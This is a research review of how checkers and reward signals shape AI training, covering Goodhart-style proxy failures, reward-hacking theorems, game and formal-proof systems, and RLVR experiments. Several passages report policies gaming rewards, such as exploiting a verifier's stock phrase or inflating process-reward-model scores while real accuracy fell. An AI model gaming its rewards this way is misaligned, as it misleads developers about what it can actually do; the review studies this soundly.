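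So an error rate that developers measure before training can be badly misleading. They also need to know whether the policy ever produces the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brings. A mistake in the answer key gives the policy less to exploit, because it affects one problem and the policy does not choose its problems. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet extended the analysis behind J to errors that a policy can exploit.

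### Paying for the part that can be measured

When the criterion is a proxy, even a verifier with J = 1 can reward the wrong behavior. Economists have studied a similar problem in the design of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

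In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the employer can pay a bonus only for the measured task. Suppose how burdensome the work is to the worker depends only on total effort. An hour on either task is then equally burdensome, but an hour on the measured task earns more, so with any bonus the worker puts all their effort into that task. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker does not mind risk. This result assumes that workers will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

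The conclusion changes if the tasks help each other. When the employer can measure the first task without error, and the best plan involves some effort on both, the best bonus is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is the rate at which work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the cost of extra work on the unmeasured task rises as more of it is done. If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1 and the tasks compete, with C₁₂ = 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If work on one task makes the other easier, with C₁₂ = −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, because strong rewards for the measured task also benefit the unmeasured one.

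*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the problem of specifying rewards for AI to this economic work. The comparison is loose because a language model, unlike a worker, doesn't divide a working day between tasks. Training might still improve one quality at the expense of another, for example by rewarding short answers that leave out explanations. But learning to solve equations could also improve the model's explanations, and the economic model can't predict which will happen.

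### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a machine that optimizes an incomplete objective indefinitely. In one example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The system's true value is the sum of its scores on all four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

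Suppose the two rewarded scores start at 1 and the two unrewarded scores, diversity and well-being, start at 7, for a total of 16, and no score can fall below zero. If the system moves resources evenly from the unrewarded pair to the rewarded pair, the total first rises to 20, when every score is 5. It then falls back to 16, when the rewarded scores are 7 and the unrewarded scores are 1, and ends at about 14.1 when the unrewarded scores reach zero. The rewarded scores rise throughout, so the designers would need another measure to know when to stop.

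The general theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns in every attribute, together with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall a long way. If it can fall far enough, the final value can be arbitrarily low, whereas the floor at zero in the example limits the damage.

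Training a language model does not necessarily meet these conditions. A model can learn to write correct code without making it unreadable, although it may make it unreadable if that passes the tests more often. The theorem also assumes that the machine optimizes its objective as far as possible, but most training stops well before that.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes can prevent the loss. If the machine holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain on a properly chosen proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, people can keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the moment, which works if the machine neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than people can respond.

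### Rare responses with enormous rewards

The drift penalty in RLHF is a cruder safeguard. It is proportional to the KL divergence, which averages, over the new policy's outputs, the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. Developers hope the penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail even when the policy changes very little. The paper writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error.

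A policy can raise its average reward by 10 points if 1% of its responses have errors worth at least 1,000 points, or if 0.01% have errors worth at least 100,000. How far the policy must drift to do this depends on how rare such errors were at the start. The table compares a heavy-tailed case, where the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, with a light-tailed case, where the chance is e^(−t).

| Size of error | Share of responses needed | Drift, heavy tail | Drift, light tail |
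|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the drift needed for the same gain shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger. A policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift and no improvement in true quality. With a light tail, the drift needed stays near 10, so the penalty restrains the policy. If the light-tailed error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality indefinitely.

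Kwa and colleagues think that reward errors are probably not independent of quality in practice, and the independence assumption is hard to weaken. They construct a case in which the errors average zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for ever higher reward does not improve quality. The two reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so they suggest that this kind of dependence explains why policies get worse in experiments that optimize reward models too hard. The existence of a terrible policy with little drift also does not mean that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think reward and drift would more likely grow together.

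A pass-or-fail verifier avoids this failure because no response can earn more than 1, but it can still be exploited with the stock phrase. Raising the share of attempts that contain the phrase from 1% to 100% requires a KL divergence of only ln(100), or about 4.6. For a trigger that starts at one in a billion attempts, the required divergence is about 20.7, so the penalty protects better against rare triggers than common ones.

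### Whether any proxy is completely safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask which proxies could never mislead training. They call a proxy *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth 2 points to the owner. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom produces no such conflict between any two choices of rooms.

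The proxy is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and kitchen, which is worth 2 points to the owner but scores 1 on the proxy. Another cleans the attic and bedroom 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing, which averages 1.2 points on both measures. The second policy scores higher on the proxy even though it is worth less to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. Potential-based bonuses pass this test because they leave the whole ranking unchanged. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not remove this limit. But for a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy that simplifies or refines the true ranking always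 exists, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently.

Language models do choose their words at random, but the theorem applies only to sets of policies that can vary freely in every direction. A network with a limited number of parameters can represent only a thin slice of all possible policies, and the proof does not show whether the result holds there.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is also very strict, because it counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, even over policies that training would never reach. For example, a robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would score badly on a dishwashing proxy, but training a dishwashing robot would not produce that policy anyway. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and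 reward hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that base policy. This definition makes guarantees possible, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one for its method of correcting a proxy.

None of these theorems gives the probability that an ordinary training run will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that as of 2022 developers had usually been able to avoid hacking. They also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to study reward hacking, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often it happens elsewhere.

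## Case histories: games, formal proofs and program search

In Go, the proxy and the goal are the same, because the rules determine who has won and winning is all anyone wants from a Go program. Formal proof and some optimization problems come close to this, and AI has had many of its most striking successes in these areas.

A checker can contribute to such a success in three ways. It can train the model by supplying rewards that change its parameters. It can guide a search by scoring candidates, so that the system builds on the best ones while the model stays the same. Or it can confirm a finished result that the system found without it. A case supports verifier's law only if the checker helped to find the result, through training or search.

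### Learning Go from wins and losses

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go Without Human Knowledge*. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate, between −1 and +1, of who will win. The network starts out random and improves by repeating a loop:

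1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using the network's probabilities to pick moves to explore and its estimates to judge where they lead. The more a move gets explored, the more likely the program is to play it.
2. When the game ends, the rules give the winner +1 and the loser −1.
3. Training moves the network's estimate for each position towards the final result. It also moves the probability of each move towards the share of exploration that the move received.

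If the network gave a move a 10% chance and the search spent 60% of its simulations on it, training raises that probability towards 60%. The only outside feedback is one result per game, but the program learns far more from it than GRPO does from a pass-or-fail reward, because the result labels every position in the game and the search supplies a separate target for every move. The program also always has wins to learn from, because it plays a copy of itself and each side wins about half the time, however weak it is. Even odds also make each result as informative as possible.

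AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves. After three days and 4.9 million training games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within 24 hours of training. The experiment compared reinforcement learning with imitation, so it does not show how a vaguer reward would have affected the results.

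Search also accounted for much of the program's strength during play. The strongest version had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, was rated 3,055. A lead of 200 points on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four.

AlphaZero (2018) applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and it won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match. Over the full nine-hour training run, about 5,000 of Google's specialized chips generated 44 million games, or about 1,360 a second. Few tasks outside games can be scored exactly at close to that rate.

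### A clear score that nobody reaches

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope and get past a rolling skull to pick up a key worth 100 points. Nothing before the key earns a point, and many wrong moves are fatal. In 2015 DeepMind reported that its deep Q-network, which learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, averaged 0 points on this one, while a professional games tester averaged 4,367. The same method easily beat the tester at Breakout, where even random play soon earns points by hitting bricks.

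Both games have exact, automatic scores. Theory predicts this difference, since a policy that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Later programs kept the same scoring and changed how the player explored.

One approach rewards the player for novelty. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained one network to predict the output of another, whose parameters were random and fixed. Its predictions were poor on unfamiliar screens and improved as the player revisited them, so the prediction error served as a bonus for reaching new places. The player averaged about 8,150 points. Once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it sometimes jumped back and forth over the skull, because dangerous encounters were rare enough to stay novel and keep earning the bonus.

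*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) kept an archive of the situations it had reached, grouping screens that looked alike when shrunk to a few dozen pixels. It repeatedly picked a situation from the archive, restored the game to that point and tried random moves from there, so it did not have to get past the early ladders each time. This found high-scoring routes, but only as fixed sequences of moves. To turn a route into a robust policy, the researchers started training near the end of the route, where the next reward was close, and moved the starting point back as the policy improved.

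Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points, or more than 650,000 with some hand-coded knowledge of the game. It needs an environment that a program can reset to an earlier point at will, which is possible in a simulator but not in a hospital or a negotiation.

### How AlphaProof used a proof checker

Lean, which dates from 2013, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents this checking as the answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where researchers have to rely on more results than they can check themselves.

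People usually build Lean proofs out of tactics, commands that replace the current goal with simpler ones. Suppose the goal is to prove a formula for every whole number n. The induction tactic replaces it with two goals: prove the formula for 0, and prove that if it holds for n then it holds for n + 1. After each tactic, Lean returns either an error or the goals that remain. When no goals remain, the proof is complete.

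This turns proving into a one-player game. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) presented a Lean prover trained on this game that could solve some high-school competition problems. DeepMind's AlphaProof plays it much as AlphaZero plays chess. Its network proposes tactics and estimates how far each position is from a finished proof, and a tree search decides which tactics to explore. AlphaProof loses a point for each tactic, which favors short proofs. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

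AlphaProof needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million ordinary maths problems into roughly 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm to training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove, and Lean could check either result exactly. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants, such as special cases, and trained on those before returning to the original. Some variants were easy enough to solve, so AlphaProof had successes to learn from even when it had none on the original problem.

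At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. People translated the problems into Lean by hand because the translations had to be correct. AlphaProof and a second system that handled geometry together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, though some solutions took up to three days and contestants get nine hours in total. Lean's proof checks provided the training signal for the network, its feedback guided the search, and its final check confirmed that the proofs were correct.

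A year later, OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard without Lean. According to Scientific American, each olympiad problem requires a written proof of several pages rather than a short numerical answer that a program could check against a key. Former medallists graded the model's proofs. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the three researchers responsible, describes their method as general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks instead of formal verification. The two systems faced different problems and started from different models, so comparing their scores does not show which method is better. But OpenAI's result shows that a formal checker was not necessary for this level of mathematics.

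### The machine proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI moved from competition problems to research. In August OpenAI announced ten results on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

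The next month, OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. They proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can start at rest, under a smooth force, and still reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that exchanged messages, ran code and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. A separate model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof.

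On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most came from one prompt to one agent, so large teams of agents were not essential. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The company promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, which again suggests that formalization came after discovery.

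In these three announcements, OpenAI does not disclose what rewards it used to train the models. Results from Lean's proof checks may have been among them, as they were for the company's prover in 2022. Grades from other models or from people may have played a larger part, and the olympiad team's account makes that plausible. OpenAI also does not say whether the Navier–Stokes agents, which could run code, used Lean during the search. For these results, the company describes using Lean only to confirm proofs that the models had already found. The results are therefore strong evidence of what AI can do in a field where exact checking is possible, but weak evidence that exact checking produced the ability.

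Confirmation is still valuable because it separates results people can rely on from those a reader has yet to check. About 45% of the October papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formalizing mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. But a paper's Lean code does not always cover its main claim. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the main theorem, by Xena's count. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code establishes only a corollary.

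Even when the code does state the main theorem, somebody has to confirm that it states it correctly. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Leaving out the word "positive" makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as grammatical, though it would reject any proof of it.

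Some of these slips are much harder to catch than others. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The theorem's formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026). The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena knows of nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully, and regards the existence of the proof as the best evidence that they are right. A mistake in the catalogue would probably make the statement false, and so impossible to prove.

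Exact checking can also require a lot of computing resources. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Search without retraining

A checker can also improve solutions while the model stays fixed. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve then repeats three steps:

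1. **Propose.** It picks a program from its database, shows it to a language model with other high-scoring programs and their scores, and asks for a change to the code.
2. **Score.** It runs the changed program and the evaluator computes a score.
3. **Select.** It stores the result, favoring high scores but keeping some variety, so that the search does not settle too early on one idea.

Wei calls AlphaEvolve a clever form of guess-and-check and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A candidate consists of a position and an angle for each small hexagon. The evaluator checks that none overlap, then computes the side length of the smallest outer hexagon that encloses them. AlphaEvolve reduced the best known length from 3.943 to 3.931. Because the score is continuous, the evaluator can rank two arrangements even when both fall short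 of the record.

AlphaEvolve stores everything it learns about a problem in its database of programs, and it starts the next problem with the same language model. Wei points out that fitting a single problem would count as overfitting in ordinary machine learning, where the aim is to do well on new problems. Here the aim is to solve one valuable problem, so a method that works only on that problem is good enough.

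DeepMind also tested how much the loop contributes by turning selection off and giving the language model the same starting program every time. Results got worse on both tasks tested, including matrix multiplication. The model and the evaluator were unchanged, so the gain came from using the scores to decide which programs to build on. This is closer to a controlled experiment than most case histories, although it varied whether the system used a clear signal rather than how clear the signal was.

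### From 49 multiplications to an exponent of 9/4

Matrix multiplication shows how the kind of checker affects which results a system can reach. The usual way of multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7, though it needs more additions. A larger matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of blocks, and the blocks divided again, so the saving recurs at every level. The number of operations for n × n matrices then grows as about n^2.81 instead of n³.

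AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in 2022, turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that encodes the matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a simple array, which corresponds to one scalar multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain. The player loses a point for each move, so the highest possible score corresponds to the method with the fewest multiplications. AlphaTensor used the score to train its network and guide its search, as AlphaZero did. AlphaEvolve later worked on the same problem by rewriting the code of a numerical search program, without training a network.

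| Method | Multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices | Where it works | Exponent when repeated on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 64 | all numbers | 3 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 49 | all numbers | 2.807 |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | arithmetic modulo 2 | 2.777 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | complex numbers | 2.792 |

Neither program came near the record for the exponent itself. By 2024 mathematicians had lowered the record to about 2.371, as Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). They did this with arguments about what happens as matrices grow without limit. An evaluator can count the multiplications in a 4 × 4 method, but it cannot run a method at every size.

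On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for complex numbers. Other researchers soon re-proved the bound and extended it to every number system in which division works. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026) gave an explicit algorithm. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2.

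A search like AlphaEvolve's could not have established that second half, which is a claim about every possible algorithm. Scoring more candidates never shows that no better one exists. A proof checker can verify such a claim because the proof covers all the candidates at once. OpenAI's Lean version states the exponent in a short file, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports rebuilding that version and passing it through two separate proof checkers, to guard against a bug in either one.

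The theorem does not rule out large improvements from searches at small sizes. Its bound for fixed sizes implies that multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes at least 12 multiplications or divisions, far below the 48 multiplications in AlphaEvolve's algorithm.

### Successes without a failure rate

AlphaGo Zero's success at Go showed that a clear signal can be enough in at least one domain. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) similarly calls the AI mathematics of early 2026 an "existence proof" that machines can make important contributions to research. It is harder to find out how often the same methods fail, because laboratories choose what to announce. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Willison noted that it had not revealed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

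In October OpenAI reported that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 with solutions or progress make up about 9%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI describes 63% of those 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. Low rates are unsurprising for open research problems, but they show that having an exact standard of success does not guarantee meeting it. In September OpenAI had also set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize Problem. It moved them to Navier–Stokes when that looked most promising, and did not announce a solution to any of the others.

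AlphaEvolve's developers tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. However, the developers chose the problems, and could choose only ones for which they could write an evaluator.

Publishing every attempt at a fixed set of problems avoids most of this selection. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, consisted of ten research problems, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents its model's attempts at all ten. But these attempts could not be checked quickly and automatically. The problems call for long arguments in specialized fields, and OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether the attempts are correct without expert review.

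## Experiments: training language models on answers a program can check

OpenAI's proofs show what its models can do after training, but not what the training contributed. DeepSeek was more open about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, publishing the starting model, the reward rules and the course of the run. Many later studies build on that experiment or challenge it.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. Developers usually train such a model to imitate worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit the model's exploration.

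The reward gave equal weight to two rules. The first gave credit for a correct result, which meant matching the answer key in mathematics or passing the test cases in programming. The second gave credit for putting the reasoning between the right pair of tags. Neither rule measured whether the reasoning made sense.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%, well above the average score of human competitors. Attempts also grew steadily longer, although neither rule rewarded length. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the policy increasingly rechecked its steps and tried alternatives, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became far more common. GRPO alone can produce this if attempts that include double-checking succeed more often, because it reinforces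 every token in a successful attempt, including "wait".

DeepSeek cut attempts off at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit. Accuracy and length both jumped after that, so some of the accuracy gain may have come from more attempts finishing.

The reward did not measure readability, and the policy's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance.

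DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning, whether to score whole answers or single steps, because they risk reward hacking and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. When training R1 for general helpfulness, DeepSeek used a learned reward model only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, since longer use could lead to reward hacking. This evidence is a developer's experience rather than a controlled comparison. No version of R1-Zero differs only in using a learned reward, so the run shows what answer checking can do but not how much worse a learned reward would have been.

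### How gains grow with compute

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. These figures come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours of their own studying what additional training buys. They found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

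R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the value R(C) approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute needed to make half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

| Compute used | Share of eventual gain, B = 1 | Share of eventual gain, B = 2 |
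|---|---|---|
| Half of C_mid | 33% | 20% |
| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| Twice C_mid | 67% | 80% |
| Four times C_mid | 80% | 94% |
| Eight times C_mid | 89% | 98% |

In one comparison, the best recipe had a B of about 2. At that value, doubling compute from C_mid adds 30% of the eventual gain, and the next doubling adds only 14%.

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours. The curve closely predicted accuracy over the next 50,000. They measured accuracy on problems held out from the training collection, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of problem.

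All these runs used automatic checking, but their ceilings differed, so a clear reward only partly determines how far a model will improve. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61 in one setup, though it mattered much less for the same model once the other improvements were in place. Allowing longer attempts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time also raised the ceiling, which fits the theory that a model learns little from problems it is almost certain to solve.

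Some researchers instead fit a straight line to scores plotted against the logarithm of compute, so that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. In April 2026, Meta reported that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose this way. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the line and an S-curve to two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight.

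The researchers then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. The straight line can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Both the line and the S-curve predicted maths scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning, so smooth growth on the training task does not guarantee smooth growth on other tasks.

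### Rewarding each step

With a reward only for the final answer, GRPO treats the good and bad steps of a failed attempt alike. A reward for each step could locate the mistake, and could also give the policy something to learn from when every attempt fails.

VinePPO, a method from 2024, gets step rewards using only the answer check. It generates several continuations from points partway through an attempt. If six of eight continuations succeed from the end of step 14 but only one of eight succeeds from the end of step 15, step 15 was probably the mistake. But running eight continuations after each step of a 20-step solution takes 160 extra partial attempts for every original one.

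Training a *process reward model*, a neural network that scores each step, takes fewer resources but brings back the problems of learned rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that about a fifth of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known collection of human judgements of steps, are wrong. Even a good process reward model can lose accuracy during training if nobody updates it, because the policy starts producing steps unlike those the reward model learned from.

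The survey also describes cases in which policies gamed process reward models. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used such a model's scores as the reward for the whole attempt. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 71.11% to 31.16% even as the reward rose. Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with GRPO that earned steadily higher scores from a process reward model, but 43% of the gain vanished when they rephrased the policy's responses, so much of the improvement came from wording that the model scored highly.

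The GSM8K run replaced the answer check with step scores, so it does not show that adding step scores to an answer check is harmful. Agrawal and colleagues avoided the hacking by using the process reward model only when every attempt in a group had failed. When a group had both correct and incorrect answers, the answer check alone determined the reward.

So far, these cases favor an accurate reward at the end over detailed step rewards that a model can exploit. They don't show how often step rewards fail. Even a perfect check of each step would not be enough, because a valid step may not bring the model closer to a solution. Lean can confirm that a tactic is legal, but AlphaProof still needed a learned estimate of how close it was to a finished proof.

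### New ability or greater reliability

R1-Zero's improvement on the AIME could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it became more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

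In practice p is unknown, so researchers make more than k attempts and calculate how often a random selection of k of them would include a success. With one success in four attempts, pass@2 is 50%, because three of the six possible pairs include the success.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

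| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more problems if it gets enough tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

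The researchers also followed a single training run, in which accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% but pass@256 fell. The pattern persisted when they tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, more attempts per problem, and more random sampling from the trained model. When they instead used distillation, training a smaller model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, its pass@k rose above the base model's at every k they tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR, as developers then practiced it, makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while learning from a stronger model can expand the range of problems it can solve.

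They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. The base model already seemed likely to write such solutions. However, this check used only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions per problem from each model.

### Longer training and sounder reasoning

One reply is that most training runs stop too early and cover too few kinds of task. *ProRL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using techniques such as a penalty for drifting and periodic resets to keep the policy varied. Its developers reported strategies that went beyond the base model's. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the developers also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

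Wen and colleagues question judging a model by its final answers alone, because it can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct.

One study compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained by RLVR. The base model caught up as the number of attempts per problem (k) grew when only answers were scored, but the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to k = 1,024 when reasoning was scored too. The 2025 result is the stronger evidence because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

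Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a policy's attempts use correct reasoning. If attempts with correct reasoning reach the right answer 90% of the time and attempts with flawed reasoning reach it 20% of the time, the average reward is 0.41. With large groups, the average advantage is about +1.00 for correct reasoning and −0.43 for flawed reasoning. Training therefore favors correct reasoning as long as it leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. The explanation does not cover problems where a flawed shortcut works better. Flawed reasoning can also go undetected for a long time when the answers are correct. The policy eventually answered almost all of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of its responses to them still contained faulty reasoning.

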